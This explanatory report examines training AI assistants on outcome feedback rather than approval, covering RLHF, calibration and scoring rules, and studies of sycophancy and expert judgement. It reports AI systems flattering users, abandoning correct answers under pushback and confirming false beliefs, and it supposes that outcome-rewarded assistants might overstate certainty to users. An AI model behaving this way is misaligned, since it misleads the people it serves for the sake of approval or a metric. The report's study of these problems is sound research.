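# Training AI assistants to ground users' beliefs in outcomes instead of approval

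## Approval, outcomes and calibration: the basic ideas

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. It runs on a large language model, which developers first train to continue text. At this stage, a model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about the capital of Germany instead of answering, an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. To turn the model into an assistant, developers rely partly on people's judgements about which answers are better. People make these judgements as they read, usually well before anyone could know whether an answer was good advice.

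The alternative discussed here is an assistant that helps users hold beliefs that events can correct, and that developers train at least partly on how things turned out. The idea draws on older studies of human judgement, in which researchers asked why some experts learn how much they know and others never do.

### Training on preferences

The standard method of training on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert divides it into three steps. First, developers train the language model on example questions with good answers, so that it learns to reply to requests. Next, they have people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. They use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, called the preference model or reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. In the last step, the assistant answers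 new requests, the preference model scores the answers, and a trial-and-error algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 system that established this approach, used about 33,000 requests for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step.

The mathematics of the preference model is short, and it makes plain what the number means. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, the model's predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

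1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Developers fit the scores by penalising the scoring model when it assigns a low probability to the choice a person made. The training data contains only the request, the two responses and the person's choice. The score therefore predicts which response a reader will pick, and developers train the assistant to write responses that readers will pick.

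Suppose a café owner asks whether she should start opening on Sundays. One answer is warm and well organised and lays out a launch plan. Another warns that Sundays will probably lose money given her current weekday trade, and asks for her figures. A rater choosing between them has only the text to judge, because the Sunday sales figures do not exist yet and the rater will never see them. Qualities that make advice look good, such as fluency, order, confidence and agreement with what the owner plainly hopes, can therefore earn reward whether or not the advice is sound. Even a conscientious rater establishes only that one answer is better than the other, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong.

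An approval signal is a rating or preference that someone gives an answer before its consequences are known, such as the paid rater's choice or a user's thumbs-up. Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a prediction, a decision or a piece of advice. In this case, it is the money taken at the till.

Approval is sometimes the right measure. If the owner had asked for a poem about her café, her liking it would be nearly the whole point, and no later event could overturn that. Raters also value truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in 15,000 comparisons of the kind developers use for RLHF, truthfulness made an answer more likely to win. But so did agreement with the user's existing views, which was among the best predictors. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy: agreeing with, flattering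 or deferring to a user at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a ChatGPT update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward was noticeably more sycophantic. Users who tried it before release had seemed to like it, but the company withdrew it within days of launch.

Developers no longer lean on approval alone. By 2026 RLHF is one part of a longer process, and another part rewards answers that a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. That removes the rater's taste from the matter, but it requires an answer that someone can check during training. The café question has no such answer until June. (The vocabulary can mislead here. An "outcome reward model" in this literature predicts whether a chain of reasoning ends in the right answer, which has nothing to do with outcomes in a user's life.)

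### Calibration and the Brier score

Outcome feedback is of little use unless there is a definite prediction to compare it with. "Sunday opening could well pay off" is too vague, because it is compatible with any takings. "There is a 70% chance that the café will take more than €600 on an average Sunday in June" specifies a result that can be checked against the till receipts. Given many such predictions, we can check whether events the speaker rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

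Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely will happen. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, since a single 70% event failing to happen is not evidence of a mistake. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six sets of questions to eleven language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. The models' confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On the hardest version of one task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true chance of success was under 10%.

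A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for outdoor plans. A colleague who says 10% on two days out of three and 70% on the third is just as well calibrated if it rains on 10% and 70% of those days respectively, and the colleague's forecasts are much more useful. They have more of what statisticians call sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the goal of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

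A scoring rule combines both qualities into one number by comparing a stated probability with what happened. A forecaster who knows the rule may state a probability they don't believe to get a better score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". In 1950 he proposed the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

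Take an event with a true chance of 60%. A forecaster who says 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 or 0.64, and 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. In general, for a true chance q and a stated probability p, the expected score works out to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster has no control over the first term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second term is the penalty for stating something other than their true probability. Here it is 0.2² = 0.04, and it is zero only when p equals q. A rule like this, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state their true probability, is called a proper scoring rule.

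Many reasonable-looking rules lack the property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result instead of its square, an honest forecast of 60% would receive an average penalty of 0.48 and a forecast of 100% only 0.40, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The Brier score also distinguishes between the two weather forecasters, with an expected penalty of 0.21 for the one who always says 30% and 0.13 for the colleague.

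Under a proper scoring rule, honesty gives the best score on average, but not every time. In the 60% example, the forecaster who exaggerates to 80% gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is six times in ten. Honesty does better overall only because the exaggerator's penalty is so much larger the other four times. Anyone who learns from a handful of results may well learn the wrong lesson. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the benchmark for an unskilled forecaster, and the honest forecaster's 0.24 in the 60% example barely beats it. On an event with a 95% chance, an honest forecast scores about 0.05. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery insist that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. A user who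 asks an assistant about easy matters will look like a better forecaster than one who asks about hard ones.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who ask for an assistant "grounded in outcomes" may want any of three things. The first is an assistant whose own claims are accurate. The second is an assistant that developers reward for the results of its advice. The third is a user whose beliefs depend on results, meaning that she expects something definite, finds out what happened, and changes her mind if she was wrong. The café example shows how each can occur without the others.

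Suppose first that the assistant estimates a 40% chance of taking €600 on an average Sunday, and that its estimates on such questions have an excellent record. Its developers trained it on published data and never learn how any café does. The owner skims the answer, remembers it as encouraging, and opens on Sundays. By August she has a vague sense that things are going fine. The assistant was accurate, but nobody rewarded it for results, and the owner never checked her belief against them.

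Suppose the developers now connect the assistant to the café's accounts and reward it when takings rise. Training might then favour telling every owner that Sunday opening is almost certain to succeed, because confident owners advertise more. Takings do rise, but the claim was still false when the assistant made it. The owner now also falsely believes that Sunday opening was always bound to succeed, and she may lose a lot of money by relying on that belief when she opens a second café.

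In the last version, a mediocre assistant trained on thumbs-ups makes a poor estimate but asks the owner to write down what she expects. She writes "70% that we pass €600", checks the till every Sunday in June, finds an average of €410, and lowers her opinion of the whole scheme. She revises her belief based on results, even though the assistant's forecast was inaccurate and its training didn't reward it for how the café did.

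The aims support one another. An owner who keeps a record will eventually notice that her assistant exaggerates, and an accurate assistant gives her a better starting estimate. But an accurate assistant does not automatically give its users accurate beliefs. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared the calibration of several models' confidence with that of people who read the models' answers and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. The people were much less well calibrated, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

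One response is to define calibration by the reader's forecasts instead of the assistant's claims. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a language model calibrated when its text enables users to make calibrated forecasts on related questions. For example, if a doctor reads a model's clinical notes and gives certain diagnoses a 60% probability, about 60% of those diagnoses should prove correct. This definition is closer to the owner's case than any test of the assistant's claims alone. But it doesn't ensure that users' beliefs are grounded in outcomes, because a reader can make a good forecast from a good text and never learn whether it was right. Band and colleagues trained their model on ready-made questions with known answers. They did not reward it for the user's eventual success because that would require tracing how what the user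 learned affected a decision, then passing the reward for that decision back to the model.

### Prejudgement and grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton make an influential case for rewarding assistants for results. They observe that assistants typically learn from "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges what the system proposes without seeing its consequences. They propose using grounded rewards instead, which are signals that come from the environment itself. A health assistant's reward might be based on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results.

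Their main argument is that a system which must please a judge cannot discover a strategy the judge undervalues, so the judge's understanding limits how capable the system can become. If the café's best plan is an odd one that raters would mark down, no amount of preference training will lead the system to it.

Outcome feedback can come from people as well as instruments. Silver and Sutton count a user's report as grounded when it measures a consequence, such as whether the cake was tasty, how tired the user was after exercise, or how bad the headache is now. An expert who rates the recipe is prejudging the cake, while someone who has eaten a slice is reporting a result. Whether a person's feedback counts as approval or outcome feedback therefore depends on when they give it. This explains how "likes" can appear alongside profit and error rates in Silver and Sutton's long list of possible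 grounded signals. Likes measure an outcome when the assistant's job is to make a post popular, but a like on the assistant's own advice, given before anyone has taken it, is approval.

Silver and Sutton's plan for keeping such systems under control has the same ambiguity. A user states a goal, a learned function combines grounded signals into a reward for that goal, and the user's satisfaction adjusts the function over time. They describe user feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals as the lower level. Both levels are grounded if the user reports satisfaction after seeing the results, but the top level depends on approval if she reports it because the conversation was pleasant.

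This proposal addresses the second of the three aims. It does not require the assistant to state accurate probabilities or the user to understand why her sleep improved. A grounded reward also does not guarantee good conduct, since training may favour ways of improving the measured outcome that she would not welcome.

Research on human experts bears more directly on the user. Experience alone does not make people well calibrated; much depends on the kind of feedback they get from their work. The conditions that produce calibrated experts may not carry over equally to assistants and their users. A developer can give a model thousands of questions with known answers and score every forecast, but the café owner asks once about opening on Sundays, waits three months, and may never compare what happened with what she expected.

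## Measuring the gap between approval and results

Before changing how an assistant learns, a developer needs to know whether there is a problem to fix. This requires measuring both how highly people rate the assistant and how well it serves them. If assistants rank in the same order on both measures, ratings are an adequate guide, and developers don't need to wait for users' results. Studies so far suggest that the rankings often differ, though few of them follow users long enough to measure those results.

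### One model with four manners

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied an assistant's manner without changing its knowledge. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different personas through system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the conversation. They told the objective persona to put accuracy ahead of agreement, stay respectful, and keep its position when challenged unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They told the soft-sycophantic persona to look for merit in the user's view and disagree only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona to agree even if that made it less accurate. The baseline had no persona instructions, so it shows roughly how the model behaves by default.

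On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test whose questions give no hint of what the user thinks, all four personas answered 53% to 54% of questions correctly. Their accuracy differed widely on a version of TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer from the one the model had given. By the end, the objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%.

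Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people, assigned each at random to one persona, and had them discuss three policy proposals: stronger content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated the objective persona lowest. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. The table shows these ratings as adjusted differences in points, alongside the other results.

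| Persona | Right answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Discussions that changed an opinion | Gain in email score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 36.1% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 37.7% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 35.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 38.9% | 0.24 |

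Ratings are nearly the same across the lower three rows, while accuracy under pressure falls by about fifty percentage points. A developer who saw only the ratings would have no reason to prefer the baseline to an assistant that ends up wrong nine times in ten when someone argues with it.

The effects on users are much less clear. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, and this rate did not differ significantly between personas. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, but the overall test for differences between personas narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for multiple tests. It is also hard to say whether a fall in confidence is good or bad when the question is whether a four-day week should become standard.

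In the second study, 198 other people each drafted two emails, one complaining that a shop had sent the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour. They asked their assigned persona for feedback and revised the drafts. A separate language model then graded the emails. Scores rose by about 0.3 points on average, and final quality did not differ significantly between personas. However, the 95% confidence interval for the objective persona's effect on the final score, relative to the baseline, runs from −0.13 to +0.18 points, so the study could have missed a benefit from frank feedback equal to half the average gain.

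The larger weakness is that Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks. No participant watched the objective persona keep a correct answer while another persona abandoned it, so we do not know whether people would rate it lower for that. The prompts also changed the assistant's tone, not just its readiness to agree. If participants disliked the tone, a warmer manner might restore the ratings without reducing accuracy. The emails went to an automated grader instead of a shop, so nobody found out which ones would have got the right headphones.

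### Ratings in real conversations

People in a study like this have little at stake. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude for their own purposes. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of sycophancy described earlier.) They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential", rather than disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

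The study's main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, the user voiced a suspicion, the assistant confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

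The researchers studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The researchers also examined conversations that contained signs that the harm had occurred. The share of thumbs-ups was again above average where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the assistant's guidance or adopted its value judgements. Users in the latter two groups often showed regret.

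One reading is that users give lower ratings for harm only after they have noticed it. Someone who now believes that the police are watching the house thanks the assistant for its help, while someone who regrets sending an ex-partner a message the assistant wrote doesn't. But the method produces some of this contrast. The classifier treated regret as one sign of a distorted action, and people who express regret to an assistant will tend to rate it lower. It also treated remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of an adopted belief, and people make such remarks when they are pleased. The finding about potential is less circular, since a conversation could qualify whether or not the user reacted to it.

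That finding has limits too. Users choose which conversations to rate, and they rate the whole conversation rather than a particular answer. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker reply. The pattern did hold across subject areas, so it isn't merely because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code. The grading was also approximate. Over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

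The meaning of ratings may also change over time. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, and Sharma and colleagues could not isolate a cause. One possibility they raise is that better models make fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people click thumbs-down over them, and conversations with disempowerment potential make up a larger share of those still rated.

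Research on personal conflicts supports the same conclusion. Stanford (2026) reports that in a *Science* study by its computer scientists, users of agreeable chatbots became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, but still preferred the agreeable version.

### Does a preference model correct the problem?

Developers rarely train an assistant on raw thumbs-ups alone. They usually put a preference model between users' ratings and the assistant, and that model might restrain or amplify users' taste for agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant writes N responses to the same message and the researchers keep the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the preference model rewards.

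To interpret the result, suppose 40% of an assistant's responses to some message are disempowering, for example because they give a moral verdict that the user should reach alone. With eight responses to choose from, a selector that avoids disempowering responses whenever possible picks one only if all eight are disempowering, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or less than one in a thousand. A selector that prefers disempowering responses picks one 98% of the time. If the selector's choices are unrelated to disempowerment, the rate stays at 40% however many responses there are to choose from.

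Sharma and colleagues ran the test on 360 artificial conversations, chosen from 3,600 as the most likely to draw out disempowering responses, and sampled 32 responses to each. They used a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The rate of disempowering responses neither rose nor fell substantially as N grew, much as with the indifferent selector. The preference model did not favour these responses, as users' thumbs-ups seem to, but it did not select against them either. An assistant that already tended to give disempowering responses would therefore keep doing so.

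The artificial conversations are more extreme than ordinary use, and the model that graded the responses was inconsistent, sometimes judging identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Best-of-N sampling also only chooses among responses the assistant already gives, whereas training changes the assistant itself and can raise satisfaction while reducing usefulness.

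The sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT in April 2025, had done well both in automated tests and with trial users. By OpenAI's account, the added thumbs data had weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of its favourable results. Comparing two versions on live users is sound practice, but OpenAI compared them on approval, and a version can win that comparison by flattering people.

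### Why the comparison group matters

A better evaluation would still compare groups of users but measure something different. Researchers would still need to assign users at random, because people who do well after taking advice differ in many ways from people who don't.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, shows how misleading the figures would be without it. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships with one of eight versions of the assistant, whose instructions made it more or less cautious, practical and personalised. A control group talked with it about hobbies. Everyone completed questionnaires on mood and well-being before and after the conversation,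 and about 95% returned two to three weeks later to complete them again and report whether they had followed any advice.

Of the people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. They were about as likely to follow it when the stakes were high. Yet the advice brought no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being, by 0.09 points, and at follow-up the difference had disappeared.

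Without the hobby group, the advice would have looked like a success. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice ended up with higher well-being than those who didn't, and they answered about one point more positively on a five-point scale when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. A company looking through its own records would find this pattern and might well conclude that its advice works. But the pattern was at least as strong among people who had followed a tip about a hobby. People who act on advice may already have been ready to make changes, or they may be readier to report good news, but the trial cannot distinguish these explanations.

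For the same reason, developers should treat a user's acting on advice as a sign that the assistant influenced the user, not that the advice was good. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow an assistant that flattered them more, so an assistant rewarded whenever users follow its suggestions might learn to flatter them even if it isn't rewarded for their approval.

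Both groups in this trial talked to an AI, so the result cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. General well-being is also an imprecise measure of career advice, which may take years to have an effect, and the participants had only one short conversation. A longer trial gives little reason to think that more conversation would have helped. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked for a month to versions of an AI that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. The relationship-seeking behaviour temporarily improved their mood but had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

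### Scoring what users themselves expect

Unlike well-being questionnaires, forecasts can show whether an assistant improved a user's judgement, because users commit to a figure that can later be compared with the actual one. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) used forecasts this way in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. On 21 November 2023 they asked participants to forecast six quantities at the end of December, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble, the number of commercial flights worldwide and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. Nobody knew the answers yet, so neither participants nor models could look them up or remember them.

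The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three assistants, and 991 participants remained after exclusions. The first assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions modelled on the habits of "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It was instructed to start with how often similar events had happened, weigh the evidence on each side and state its uncertainty. The second was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect past frequencies. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

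The researchers measured participants' error as the distance between their forecast and the true value, rescaled to allow averaging across questions. Error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the deliberately biased one (28% lower). The difference between the two assistants was not significant. This is odd, because the biased assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the biased one overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the superforecasting one by 20%.

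One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, accounts for much of the puzzle. On that question, people with the superforecasting assistant did slightly worse than the control group, and people with the biased assistant did better. Without it, the reductions in error become 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the biased one, and the difference is significant. Schoenegger and colleagues chose to leave the question out after seeing the data, so this second result is weaker evidence than the first. Nearly a thousand people answered the same six questions, so adding participants would reduce the uncertainty about those six but wouldn't show how the assistants perform on other questions.

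The control group also complicates the conclusion because its assistant was a weaker model that refused to forecast. We therefore can't tell how much of the benefit came from using a stronger model and how much came from hearing any number at all. Even a biased estimate may keep someone guessing the number of daily flights worldwide from being wrong by several orders of magnitude. To compare styles of assistance, researchers should give both groups the same model and vary only the style, as Schoenegger and colleagues did with their two main assistants.

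### Measuring results instead of asking about them

Asking users whether an assistant has helped is much simpler than measuring results. Programmers are a good group for testing whether such answers are accurate, because they use AI daily and researchers can time their work. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known comparison, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from their own software projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster, a gap of 39 percentage points, as the blogger Dubach (2026) notes.

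The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest, because its confidence interval was wide (2% to 39%) and the tools have improved greatly since. In February, METR (2026) described a second trial, which had begun in August 2025. Ten of the original developers completed tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new developers completed them 4% faster, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the trial was losing the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

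Evaluations of assistants have the same problem. Once people rely on an assistant, those who agree to go without it are no longer typical. A developer can avoid much of this problem by randomising users between two versions of the assistant, since nobody has to give anything up, but the trial can then show only which version is better, not whether either is better than having no assistant.

People's impressions have not become more reliable. In a spring 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a project that hardly needs one. METR looked closely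 at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and METR concluded that both were overstating the gain.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff lowered their estimates because they knew an earlier trial had found a gap between what people believed and what was measured. If that is right, learning the results of a trial helped people judge their own experience, though the staff may equally have overcorrected, or their work may differ from that of other groups.

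### Testing users again without the assistant

Even a large fall in users' forecasting error does not show that they have learned anything, because they may have copied the assistant's forecasts. Participants in Schoenegger and colleagues' study could consult their assistant throughout. If an assistant is right 75% of the time, a user who always repeats its answer will also be right 75% of the time, without being able to tell which answers are wrong.

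In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in data from an earlier experiment, where people working with a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The pairs' success may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants check a model's answers by searching online. Participants became more confident in the answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong, so a user's own checking is an unreliable substitute for a known result.

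Two additions to a trial can separate learning from copying. Researchers can record users' probabilities both before and after they see the assistant's answer, as Recchia and colleagues did, and look separately at the cases where the assistant was wrong. Some weeks later, they can test users on new questions of the same kind without the assistant. If people who used one version now forecast better than people who used another, they learned more. This matters a great deal if the aim is for users to hold beliefs that depend on results, because people don't consult an assistant about everything. It hardly matters for some other products, since a person who will always have a calculator doesn't need to practise long division.

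### A complete evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to compare its current assistant with a franker version by testing them with several hundred café owners who are deciding whether to open on Sundays. The developer randomly assigns each owner to one version. Before the conversation, each owner writes down the probability that average Sunday takings in June will pass €600, or, for those who stay closed, a probability for some other figure that will be known by the end of June. Afterwards, they give the probability again and rate the assistant. In July the developer collects the takings, scores both forecasts, and records how much each café earned overall, since an owner may forecast Sunday takings well and still lose money by opening. In the autumn the owners make new forecasts without help.

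The developer can now check whether the version with the better ratings also led to better forecasts and earnings. It should compare the two groups as a whole rather than check whether the owners who gave high ratings also did well. A café on a busy street will probably do well whatever the assistant says, and its contented owner may rate everything highly. Ratings and results could therefore be correlated even if the assistant contributed nothing.

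Such an evaluation needs more forecasts than one might expect. Take the event with a 60% chance from the earlier example, and suppose that the franker assistant leaves its users saying 60% while the flattering one leaves them saying 80%. The difference to detect in their average Brier scores is then only 0.04, the penalty for exaggeration in that example. Individual scores vary far more than that, with variances of 0.0096 in the first group and 0.0864 in the second. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of forecasts needed in each group is about

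(2.8 / 0.04)² × (0.0096 + 0.0864) ≈ 470,

provided that each forecast concerns a separate event. If both groups forecast the same events, some of the luck cancels out and about 190 events are enough. Real groups would need more, because events differ in difficulty and users in skill. The calculation also covers only the forecasts. Earnings vary so much between cafés that a difference in profit could take far more owners to detect.

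A company with millions of users can easily find 470 forecasts, but getting the results is harder. Luettgau and colleagues kept 95% of their participants for two or three weeks, but they recruited through a research platform, and a café owner has little reason to answer an email in July. Owners whose Sundays went badly may be the least inclined to reply, which would make both versions look better than they are. If the franker version had also persuaded more of the doubtful cafés not to open, the missing replies would come mostly from the other group, and the worse assistant's results would look better than they should. The developer should therefore decide at the start where the figures will come from, and report how many are missing from each group.

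## When feedback makes people good judges, and when it does not

Suppose the developer collects the takings and sends each café owner her own figures. Some owners will become better judges of their trade, while others may only become more confident. Psychologists have found the same difference among professionals, and they attribute it more to the work than to the people doing it.

### Two conditions for trustworthy intuition

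Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often confident judgements go wrong. Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it, with good results. The two psychologists expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it is a kind of recognition, in which something about the situation calls up a memory of similar cases and the memory supplies the answer.

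Recognition can be trusted only when two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues reliably predict what happens next. The person must also have had adequate opportunity to learn those cues, usually through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

Kahneman and Klein call the first condition validity, and this report calls it environment validity. Burning buildings probably give some sign before they collapse, so a commander can learn to sense danger. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers went through particular cases with them and drew out the signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Share prices are different, because if public information could predict next month's price, traders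 would already have acted on it and moved the price. Long-range political forecasting seems about as hopeless. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed political experts for years, their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her decisions improve her chances, and over enough hands her results reflect this.

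People cannot tell from their confidence whether the two conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt just as strongly that he knew each candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how coherent the available information is, whatever its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very sure. An assistant that retells a user's story fluently makes it more coherent, and so may make the user more confident, without adding any evidence.

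The two conditions fit an earlier comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein summarise. Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and personnel selectors, most of whom must predict what people will do. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a firm but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. It makes people overconfident when they carry confidence earned on one task over to another.

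Robin Hogarth, who studied how people learn from experience, distinguished between kind and wicked learning environments. A kind environment provides clear, prompt and accurate feedback. In a wicked one, feedback is distorted, ambiguous or late (Larrick and Feiler, 2015, in *Expertise in Decision Making*). Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and he infected them because he did not wash his hands in between. His feedback was fast and consistent, but each new case made him more certain of a skill he did not have.

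### Weather forecasters and physicians

Meteorologists are the standard example of experts whose feedback has helped them judge well. Public forecasts across the United States have included a probability of rain since 1965. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* that forecasters could give such probabilities reliably. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters said there was a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In many other studies, people who say they are 90% sure are right about 70% of the time.

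A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and learns within about 24 hours whether it rained, with rain defined the same way each time. She sees what happens after every forecast, whether she said 10% or 90%, and her forecasts don't affect the rain.

By contrast, physicians judging pneumonia are the usual example of overconfidence. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, first published in 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead asked physicians at an outpatient clinic how likely their patients were to have the disease. According to *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, when physicians were on average 88% confident of pneumonia, only 20% of the patients had it.

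The physicians responded sensibly to how strongly each symptom pointed to pneumonia and appeared to take proper account of how common the disease was, but their estimates were far too high.

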